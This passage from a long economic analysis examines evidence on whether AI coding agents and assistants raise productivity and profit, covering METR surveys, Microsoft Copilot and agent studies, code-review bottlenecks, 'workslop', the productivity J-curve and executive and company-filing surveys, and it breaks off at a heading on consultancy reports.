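With trials becoming harder to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

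These answers probably overstate the gains by a lot. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Looking back, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial in which AI slowed developers down. However, that trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value.

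A firm can't correct employees' estimates of their own productivity by a fixed amount, because people err in both directions. The programmers studied by Peng and colleagues guessed that Copilot had made them 35 percent more productive, which was less than the measured gain. METR's developers overestimated by about 40 percentage points. A survey can show whether employees like a tool, which matters for keeping staff. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, but the question was hypothetical, and the answer can't replace a measurement of their work.

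### Records from companies and code repositories

Company records cover far more people and more recent tools than trials do, but nobody assigned the AI at random. Most studies of these records count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) used data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers from February to December 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks with Copilot to their weeks without it, which removes lasting differences in skill. It also adjusted for hours spent coding and browsing, so that busy weeks would not make Copilot look better than it was. Engineers completed 21 percent more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39 percent more with moderate use and 40.5 percent more with heavy use.

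The researchers tested whether something other than Copilot explained the result. If engineers used more AI in productive weeks, their use of Copilot in Word and Excel should also have predicted more pull requests, but it hardly did. If a team deadline explained the result, an engineer's Copilot use should have predicted teammates' output, but that association was only 1 or 2 percent. These checks make the finding more credible than a plain correlation. Engineers might still use Copilot more in weeks when the work suits it, and the adjustment for hours can't remove that bias.

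Output barely differed between weeks of moderate Copilot use (42 to 164 interactions) and weeks of heavy use (at least 165). A firm that pays by usage may therefore pay more for heavy use without a proportional gain in output.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) has the best company data on command-line agents, which can edit many files and run programs. It covers Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. By the end of April, these engineers had merged 24 percent more pull requests (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent) than a statistical model predicted from their past output and that of engineers who used neither tool. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the tools had arrived three months earlier, the model found no effect, as it should.

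Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24 percent is the gain from agents over an existing AI tool. This comparison is unusually useful for a purchasing decision because the next-best alternative to a new agent is often the assistant the firm already pays for. However, the early adopters chose to use the agents and may have been the people with the most to gain. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

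The same study found that engineers merged more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent than in weeks when they did not: 15 percent more if they used one on three days, and 50 percent more if they used one on five or more. Part of this difference is probably due to attendance, because someone who uses an agent on five days must have worked on at least five days, while some of the weeks without an agent may have been holidays. The comparison does not adjust for hours worked, so the 24 percent figure is safer.

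Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-career engineers, which only partly fits the earlier pattern of novices gaining the most. In a survey at the company, one developer thought experienced people were best suited to using agents because they can break the work into pieces and judge the results. A firm can't assume that agents will help the same employees as autocomplete did.

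Gains may not last if faster work leaves behind code that is harder to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 percent and code complexity rose by 41 percent, and both stayed high. The study found that these problems then slowed further work.

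At Microsoft, the lift from agents did not clearly fade over four months. It was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be chance. Newer tools may explain why the Microsoft gains lasted longer, and professional teams may review code more strictly than small open-source projects, half of which had no more than three contributors. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure complexity, so the same problem could have been building up more slowly, and a firm would discover it only after the period they studied.

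The gains from AI shrink as the measure of output moves from code written to software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

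| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Published releases | 1.3 |

A vendor could cite any row of this table as the productivity gain. Of these measures, releases are closest to what a customer receives, and even a 30 percent rise in releases is substantial. But releases vary in size and quality, and Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps across four app marketplaces, although the number of new apps had grown. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

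Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, reached a less favourable result in a preliminary 2026 paper covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells tools for tracking engineering work, reports that coding became faster and code quality did not seem to suffer, but the number of features shipped did not increase significantly. The study could have missed a modest increase. In a related analysis, Chen and Stratton counted a company as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If they used the same rule in this paper, engineers who never opened the tool would make the measured effect smaller.

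### Why time saved overstates the gain

People change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. Suppose an analyst who costs $50 an hour uses AI to build a sales dashboard in one hour instead of the ten it would have taken by hand. The analyst reports saving nine hours, worth $450. But the dashboard is worth only $100 to the firm, so nobody would have spent $500 of an analyst's time on it. After paying $50 for the analyst's hour and $5 for the AI, the firm has gained $45, a tenth of the reported saving.

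METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of AI uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer today's work would have taken without it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and it normally lies between the other two. The figure for old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI makes faster, and the figure for new tasks is too high because it counts all the time that people would have needed for work they would otherwise have skipped.

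METR's example is an engineer who spends half the day writing documents and half on pull requests. AI makes pull requests $g$ times as fast and doesn't help with documents. Suppose the value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that each is worth less without the other. It is then best to go on spending half the day on each, and the three measures are

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{2}{1+1/g}, \qquad U_{\text{value}} = \sqrt{g}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{1+g}{2}$$

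| Pull requests become | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times as fast | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 20 times as fast | +90% | +347% | +950% |

The choice of measure hardly matters at a twofold speedup, but at a twentyfold speedup the results differ by a factor of ten. So as the tools improve, "time saved" becomes a worse guide to their value. The exact figures for value depend on the square-root assumption, and the ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. METR's first trial is a reason not to assume they know this.

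METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that saves far more time than it adds in value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) works out the theory. Such tasks seem to be common. One METR employee examined eight pull requests made with AI and found that work that would not otherwise have been done made up about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. A developer at Microsoft described splitting a huge test project into five files, which they would never have attempted before. The change may well have been worth making, but the hours it would once have taken don't measure its value.

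A METR study examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven staff members in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because the sessions leave out work people did without AI and partly because the LLM tended to give longer time estimates than people did.

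Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of their working days produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier the figure was 2 percent, based on only about two days out of 101. If the estimates are roughly right, AI has almost certainly increased these engineers' output, because nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day. Epoch AI cautions that the time saved is again an upper limit on the gain.

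In METR's latest estimate, from July 2026, Kwa tries to convert code output into research value. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the square-root formula gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. AI code is wordier, and a rough correction for this lowers the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the research gain to about 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, few other firms should plan on the same gain, because it applies to people who work at the company that makes the tool.

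### What a buyer can take from these studies

The evidence suggests that the agents of early 2026 make software developers more productive. The 24 percent gain at Microsoft is a reasonable starting point for a similar company, and METR's 19 percent slowdown should no longer be the default assumption. For office work outside coding, the randomised trials described here tested models from 2023 or earlier. Today's models are much better and probably save more time on suitable tasks, but these trials don't measure how much more.

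The precision a firm needs in the estimate depends on how much it spends. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month. An agent that costs $800 a month, about what the top 10 percent of Ramp's businesses spent per employee in October, pays for itself if it makes the developer's work 5.3 percent more valuable. At $10,200, the figure for the top 1 percent, the required gain is 68 percent. A 24 percent increase in pull requests would justify spending up to $3,600 a month if the extra ones were worth as much as the rest, but only $900 if they were worth a quarter as much. These calculations hold only if the firm can use the extra work, which often requires other changes.

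None of the studies can answer that last question for a particular firm, but the firm can run its own trial. Heilman and colleagues argue that Microsoft could not take Copilot away from a random group of engineers, because that would disrupt their work and push them towards other tools. They note that a company could randomise access to an improved version, but object that this would measure only the marginal improvement. A buyer who already has a cheaper assistant needs that figure for the business case. The firm could decide beforehand which finished work counts and what it is worth, then give the more expensive agent to a random half of its teams for a few months. The other teams would keep their old assistant, so fewer people would have a reason to refuse to take part or to hold back their best tasks.

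## Why saved time often does not become profit

An hour that AI saves raises profit only if the firm then spends less or earns more. Until somebody puts that hour to use, the firm pays the same salaries and earns the same revenue, and it also pays for the AI.

Suppose a developer costs a firm $150,000 a year and spends 30 percent of the job writing code. AI cuts coding time by 40 percent, which frees 12 percent of the job. If an hour of useful work is worth what the firm pays for it, the yearly gain is

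$$G = s \times t \times u \times W$$

where $s$ is the share of the job that AI speeds up, $t$ the time saved on that share, $u$ the part of the freed time that becomes useful output, and $W$ the yearly cost of the employee. If half of the freed time becomes useful output, the gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $150,000, or $9,000. A tool that costs $1,500 a month, the level at which Uber capped spending on each tool, costs $18,000 a year.

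| Freed time that becomes useful output | Yearly gain | Gain minus a $1,500-a-month tool | Gain minus a $30-a-month tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$18,000 | −$360 |
| A quarter | $4,500 | −$13,500 | $4,140 |
| Half | $9,000 | −$9,000 | $8,640 |
| All | $18,000 | $0 | $17,640 |

The expensive tool breaks even only if the developer uses all of the freed time well. A $30 assistant would break even if the developer used just 2 percent of that time well, although it probably wouldn't save as much time. Most firms also spend far less than Uber's cap, so breaking even is harder in this example than at most firms.

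First, a time saving on one task is a smaller saving on the whole job. If coding takes 30 percent of working time, a 40 percent saving on coding saves 12 percent overall, and even a tool that did all the coding instantly would save only 30 percent. The savings are smaller in ordinary office work. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025 (*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, 2026). People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, and about half of them reported almost no change. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the average saving was 1.4 percent.

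### When the next stage is the bottleneck

New code earns nothing until colleagues review it and the firm releases it. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and developers start proposing 200, the firm still releases 100 a week and the queue grows by 100. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) relates this to Goldratt's theory of constraints, which holds that speeding up a step other than the bottleneck doesn't speed up the whole process. It cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review took 91 percent longer and the teams completed only 21 percent more tasks, though most managers would still welcome that gain.

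*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025 its technology chief told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the firm set no limit on their use of AI tokens. By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled, and so had the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to reverse or repair merged code more often, so lighter human review had done no visible harm by then. But the records cover code and don't show whether customers paid for any of the extra output.

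Other firms may find it harder to hand the work to AI reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews and a survey of developers, one of whom expected to spend "8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". The survey showed no sign that AI review eliminated the difficulty. But the interviews suggest that overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI review, so the survey can't show how much worse off they would be without it.

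A faster process can also keep customers waiting longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives tasks at random and works through them in turn. For a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before work starts on a task is

$$W_q = \frac{\lambda q}{2(1-\lambda m)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, $m$ is the average human time per task in hours, and $q$ is the average of the squared time per task. Because the times are squared, a few very long tasks lengthen the queue far out of proportion to their share of the total time.

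In a hypothetical example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes 18 minutes of review, but 5 percent of tasks come back later and need ten hours of repair each.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 60 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Average wait when 0.8 tasks arrive per hour | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Average wait when 0.98 tasks arrive per hour | 24.5 hours | 12.2 hours |

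At the lower load, AI saves a fifth of the labour but triples the wait. At the higher load, AI halves the wait, because the team is already close to being overwhelmed and any saving in average time helps a great deal. The example makes manual work look better than it is, because it leaves out the rework caused by people's mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that busy reviewers have good reason to check less, since every minute of checking delays all the other tasks in the queue. This may have happened at the company that doubled its pull requests.

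### What people do with the time

Most employees who save time with chatbots say they use it for more work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other tasks, and about 30 percent said they spent more time on the same ones. Fewer than 10 percent said they took extra breaks or leisure.

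But other tasks may be worth less than the employer paid for the hour, and some exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related work that the Danish workers described, 35 percent was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent was fitting AI into the workplace. Even some people who had never used a chatbot got new work because of AI. Among teachers in this group, 10 percent reported such work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

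Suh and Oh are more pessimistic. They found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time Korean workers saved and the change in their output, and infer that workers took the gain mainly as leisure during working hours. This inference is weaker than it looks, because workers who filled the freed time with more of the same task would report higher output and no time saved, while those who moved on to a different task could report time saved and no extra output on the first one. A sample full of such workers would show no positive correlation even though none of them were idle.

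The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot show how an estimate of time saved can shrink under more careful evaluation. In the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 civil servants received licences, and users reported saving 26 minutes a day. Microsoft converted this into "nearly two weeks of time saved per year per person" and called it a significant productivity boost, but the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users in early 2025, adjusted for their jobs and their keenness on AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. That estimate also relies on self-reports, and the licences went to volunteers and people whom colleagues had nominated.

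The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) has more detail on individual tasks. The department issued 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, and 300 staff kept usable diaries of a week's work. The evaluators counted time as lost if staff didn't use Copilot's output, or if they did the task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after both adjustments |
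|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment is harsh because it treats every novel task as worthless, but it does exclude cases such as an hour and a half saved on a picture that nobody needed. The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. They made slides faster, but the slides were much worse, and in Excel they were slower and less accurate. With so few people, these results are only a rough check on the diaries.

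The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity. It said this was "not a key aim" and that it had collected little data on the question, so the finding is only weak evidence that Copilot achieved nothing. Some users said they spent the saved time on policy work, while others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk.

For an employee who costs $40 an hour, a $30-a-month licence pays for itself if it leads to nine extra hours of useful work a year, or about two and a half minutes per working day. If the licence saves roughly 19 minutes a day, the employer has to put only about an eighth of that time to good use. But the benefit is extra work, which doesn't return money to the budget that paid for the licence.

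### When colleagues repair the output

An employee can also save time by leaving the hard part to somebody else. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University call the result "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports a September 2025 online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Forty percent had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that they spent about two hours on each incident. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers used respondents' own estimates of their time and salaries to calculate a cost of $186 per employee per month, and more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

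Those two figures are inconsistent as stated, because $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees would come to $22.3 million a year. The $9 million makes sense only if the $186 applies just to the 40 percent who received workslop, or about $75 a month when averaged across all employees.

*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) points out a bigger problem with the comparison. The survey asked about poor work that respondents believed was AI-generated, but didn't find out what they would have received otherwise. People sent bad memos before LLMs, and someone who sends slop with AI might well have sent slop without it. The survey also didn't count good AI work that saved the recipient time.

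BetterUp says elsewhere that each incident took 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. If so, AI accounts for only 18 percent of the cost, or about $34 a month for each affected employee and $1.6 million a year for the organisation of 10,000. BetterUp sells coaching as a remedy for workslop, so it has little reason to emphasise the smaller number.

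AI sometimes moves work to the recipient instead of removing it, though nobody has measured the net cost. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9 percent, described AI this way. One hated receiving documents with a note to "please verify for accuracy", because the sender was handing over the job of proofreading. Someone still has to do the review, but the sender's manager may not count that person's hours.

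In the developer example, half of the freed time is about 108 hours a year, assuming 1,800 working hours. If equally paid colleagues spend a total of an hour a week, or 48 hours a year, repairing the developer's AI-assisted work, the gain falls from $9,000 to $5,000. A survey of only the developer would not measure the colleagues' repair time.

### Payroll and prices

Freed time reduces the wage bill only if the firm needs fewer people or fewer paid hours. If ten developers each save 12 percent of their time, the total equals 1.2 jobs, but it is spread across ten people, so no single job disappears. If one developer leaves and the firm doesn't hire a replacement, it saves $150,000 a year, but the expensive tool for the remaining nine costs $162,000. If nobody leaves and the firm has no use for the extra time, it saves nothing and pays $180,000 for the tool.

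Danish payroll records show no such savings up to the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official data on pay and hours, and compared how these had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Employment and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent, so any effect on pay or hours would probably have been small.

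Employers could still have gained despite these results, because profit could have risen without any change in payroll if employees produced more for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't check this. Their data also end before coding agents became common. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to LLMs, although exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone used it. Where pay rises, employees are getting part of the gain.

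Customers may get the rest of the savings through lower prices. Suppose a web-design agency charges $100,000 for a project that costs it $90,000. AI cuts the cost to $80,000, which doubles the profit to $20,000. Then rival agencies buy the same tool, and one of them bids $90,000. The first agency has to match that bid, and its profit falls back to $10,000.

The agency was still right to buy the tool. Without it, the project would cost $90,000 and sell for $90,000, leaving no profit. In a competitive market, "business as usual" therefore has to include what rivals will do. A firm that only compares its profit before and after AI can wrongly conclude that the purchase was worthless. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue as soon as the work gets quicker, unless it changes how it charges or finds more work.

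### The productivity J-curve

The main reply to the disappointing figures is that they were collected too early. A firm that wants more from AI than quicker drafts first has to retrain people, put its data in order and redesign the work. This takes money and attention now, and the benefits come later. Productivity therefore dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

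Part of the dip can come from how productivity is measured. Accounts record the hours employees spend redesigning work as a cost, but they don't usually record the better process as something the firm has produced. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the J-curve as a period when statistics underestimate productivity growth, followed by one when they overestimate it. The rest of the dip is real, because people get less done while they learn a new process.

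Electricity is the usual precedent. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and floor plan. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the work. According to Chicago Booth, productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. Growth sped up from 1915. Steam power took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics.

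Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle known as the productivity paradox. Later research, summarised by Solow and colleagues, found that computers raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions.

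These precedents show that a long delay is possible. But they are all technologies that eventually succeeded, and a technology that never paid off would have looked the same in its early years. A firm also can't wait 25 years for a return on a software subscription.

The best direct evidence on AI comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before LLM products were common. Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a 1.3 percent fall in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour, capital and materials. A second method, which tries to correct for the fact that plants choose whether to use AI, gives a loss of about 44 percent. That figure applies only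 to plants that could have gone either way on adopting AI, and the researchers say it isn't representative of digitally advanced plants.

Part of this loss came from real disruption. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. That half looks more like damage than investment, and a careful firm might avoid it.

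Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average, but a firm deciding whether to buy AI doesn't know whether it will survive. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. McElheran and colleagues don't know the year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data stop in 2022, so they can't say when the gains overtake the losses. The dip should probably be shallower for an office that buys LLM licences than for a factory that rearranges its machines.

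The developer example can show how the J-curve affects a business case. Suppose the firm spends $15,000 per developer on retraining and redesigning the work, so that AI eventually speeds up 60 percent of the job instead of 30. If the firm uses all the freed time, the gain rises to $36,000 a year, twice the price of the tool. But the gain is only $9,000 in the first year and $18,000 in the second. After paying for the tool and the retraining, the firm loses $24,000 in the first year, breaks even in the second and gains $18,000 a year from the third. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it has a net loss of $8,300 after three years and a net gain of $4,000 after four.

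A manager who judged this project after two years would cancel something worthwhile. But if the firm never redesigns the work, it can gain at most $18,000 a year, which is what the tool costs, so the project will never make a profit.

### Telling a late return from a missing one

A firm that has only bought AI licences can't use the J-curve to explain weak returns, because it has made no investment that could pay off later. To make that argument, a firm should be able to point to specific spending on training, data or new processes, and say which bottleneck each expense was meant to remove.

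The gain should also grow as people get more practice. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with continued use to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. The study by He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, which suggests that practice mattered more than the new models. However, they couldn't see which model each developer used, and developers chose when to start. There was almost no gain in the company's older code, so waiting for the gain to grow may not help every team.

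A firm can run a similar check by comparing how teams that started early and teams that started later perform on the same date with the same tools. If the early teams are not ahead after a year, practice isn't producing much. If everyone improves only when a new model comes out, the firm could have waited for that model and avoided the early losses.

More output per person is not itself profit, so the firm should also track the later stages of the work. Useful signs of a return are a shorter time from a customer's request to a finished release, fewer hours of review and repair per release, and less spending on contractors or overtime. Extra sales are also a sign if the firm can trace them to the AI. If the return is only delayed, the first two measures should improve before it appears in the accounts. If developers propose twice as many changes but customers wait just as long, the firm has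 a bottleneck that it should fix before buying more AI.

The firm should also write down in advance how large the gain must be and by when. In the four-year example, a reasonable condition is that the yearly gain covers the $18,000 tool by the end of the second year. Without a deadline, a manager with budget left can keep saying that the return is just late.

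## What firms report about profit and productivity

Most executives say AI has not yet made their firms more productive, and they would probably have noticed a large gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three.

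### What executives see

These surveys are more trustworthy than most. Central banks ran three of them and Macquarie University ran the Australian one, and none of these institutions had AI services to sell. They recruited a mix of firms meant to resemble each national economy, and in the United States and Britain they telephoned to confirm that respondents held the jobs they claimed.

Yotzov and colleagues measured AI use by giving executives a list that included text generation, image creation, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. They measured productivity by asking how AI had "affected the volume of sales per employee in your business". Executives could report no effect, or an increase or decrease that was either small (below 5 percent) or large (above 5 percent). The researchers counted small effects as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent, which gave an average gain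 of 0.29 percent over three years.

The 89 percent includes firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms reported no effect, then about 16 percent of the firms that did use AI reported one, and the average gain among AI users was about 0.4 percent. That is still small, but only 41 percent of firms used AI to generate text, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The forecast of 1.4 percent is less certain than what executives reported about the past. Their forecasts range from 0.9 percent in Germany and Australia to 2.3 percent in the United States, where employees answering the same question expected only 0.9 percent. Yotzov and colleagues trust the executives partly because they have predicted their own firms' sales well. However, in one of the panels, when a firm expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than another's, they typically grew only about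 5 points faster. Predicting the effect of a technology that changes every few months must be harder than predicting sales.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American finance chiefs about productivity in two ways, in a survey that Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks ran at about the same time. One question was how much AI had changed output per worker. Other questions were how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed the number of employees, from which the researchers calculated an implied gain:

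$$\text{implied gain} = \text{change in revenue due to AI} - \text{change in headcount due to AI}$$

with both changes in percent. A finance chief who says that AI made workers 2 percent more productive, but that it raised revenue by 0.5 percent and left headcount alone, has an implied gain of only 0.5 percent.

| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| As finance chiefs reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
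| As implied by revenue and headcount | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Finance chiefs perceived a gain three times as large as the one their own answers implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the revenue is delayed, because the implied gain for 2026 roughly equals the reported gain for 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same finance chiefs, who may have been too optimistic about 2025. The gap would also appear if the time saved never led to more sales.

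The implied measure also misses some benefits. If AI cuts a firm's bill for outside lawyers by $200,000 while revenue and headcount stay the same, profit rises but the implied gain is zero. The study found larger implied gains at firms that bought AI to improve products or reach customers, but no clear relationship between implied gains and the aim of cutting costs. The missed savings may partly explain this pattern, so it doesn't show that cost-cutting projects fail.

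The median firm had 118 employees and spent $2,000 on AI in 2025, too little to expect a visible change in its results. It planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. Firms that invested in 2025 had an implied gain 1 percentage point higher than firms that didn't, though they may have differed in other ways. Among firms that had not invested, 42 percent thought the technology was immature and only 18 percent said it was too expensive.

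### What accounts and filings show

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) combined a European Investment Bank survey with company accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, mostly at medium-sized and large firms.

The researchers matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the Americans' AI adoption rate to predict the European firm's. Comparing adopters directly with other firms could mislead, because a well-run firm may be both more productive and quicker to buy AI. A German machine maker's good management can't have caused American machine makers to buy AI, so the matching removes this source of bias. The method still fails if something else affected both groups. For example, if demand for a certain kind of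 machine boomed worldwide, American makers might have had more money for AI while German makers sold more per worker, and the method would lead the researchers to attribute the German increase to AI.

Even if the 4 percent estimate is right, it measures productivity, not profit. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker, rather than to job cuts. For example, if AI raises the value an employee produces from $100,000 to $104,000 a year, but the extra equipment and software cost $3,000 a year, only $1,000 is left for the firm and its employees to share.

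In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared whole industries and also found that those with more AI use had faster productivity growth in recent years. The difference was similar in Europe and the United States. The researchers do not claim that AI caused it. Software and finance adopted AI early and might have grown faster anyway.

Results for the largest American companies are harder to interpret. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (November 2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded in the business), based on what it wrote about AI in its annual filings from 2016 to 2025. These filings are probably more reliable than press releases because companies face legal penalties for false statements in them. But a company that uses chatbots to draft emails has no reason to mention it,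 so a score of 1 doesn't mean that nobody there uses AI.

In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial result. Two-thirds of these companies were in the technology sector. Yu and colleagues compared profit margins at different scores, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Outside technology, companies that scored 3 had margins 2.7 percentage points lower than those that scored 1, while companies that scored 5 had margins 12.6 points higher. Technology companies that scored 5 had margins about 5 points higher.

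The researchers see a J-curve for non-technology companies, with profit dipping before it rises. I would not put much weight on it. The dip was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for yearly changes within each industry. The gain remained, but only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score. Profit margins also varied widely, and at least one company lost more than eight times its revenue in a year, so a few unusual companies could strongly affect the results for such a small group.

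The scoring also builds in part of the relationship with profit, because a score of 5 required AI to be a "core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". A company that used AI in every department but earned nothing from it would have had trouble meeting that definition. The study found no significant relationship between AI adoption and revenue per employee, so the higher margins would have to come from lower costs, higher prices or something unrelated to AI. Yu and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and that successful companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

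### What consultancies report

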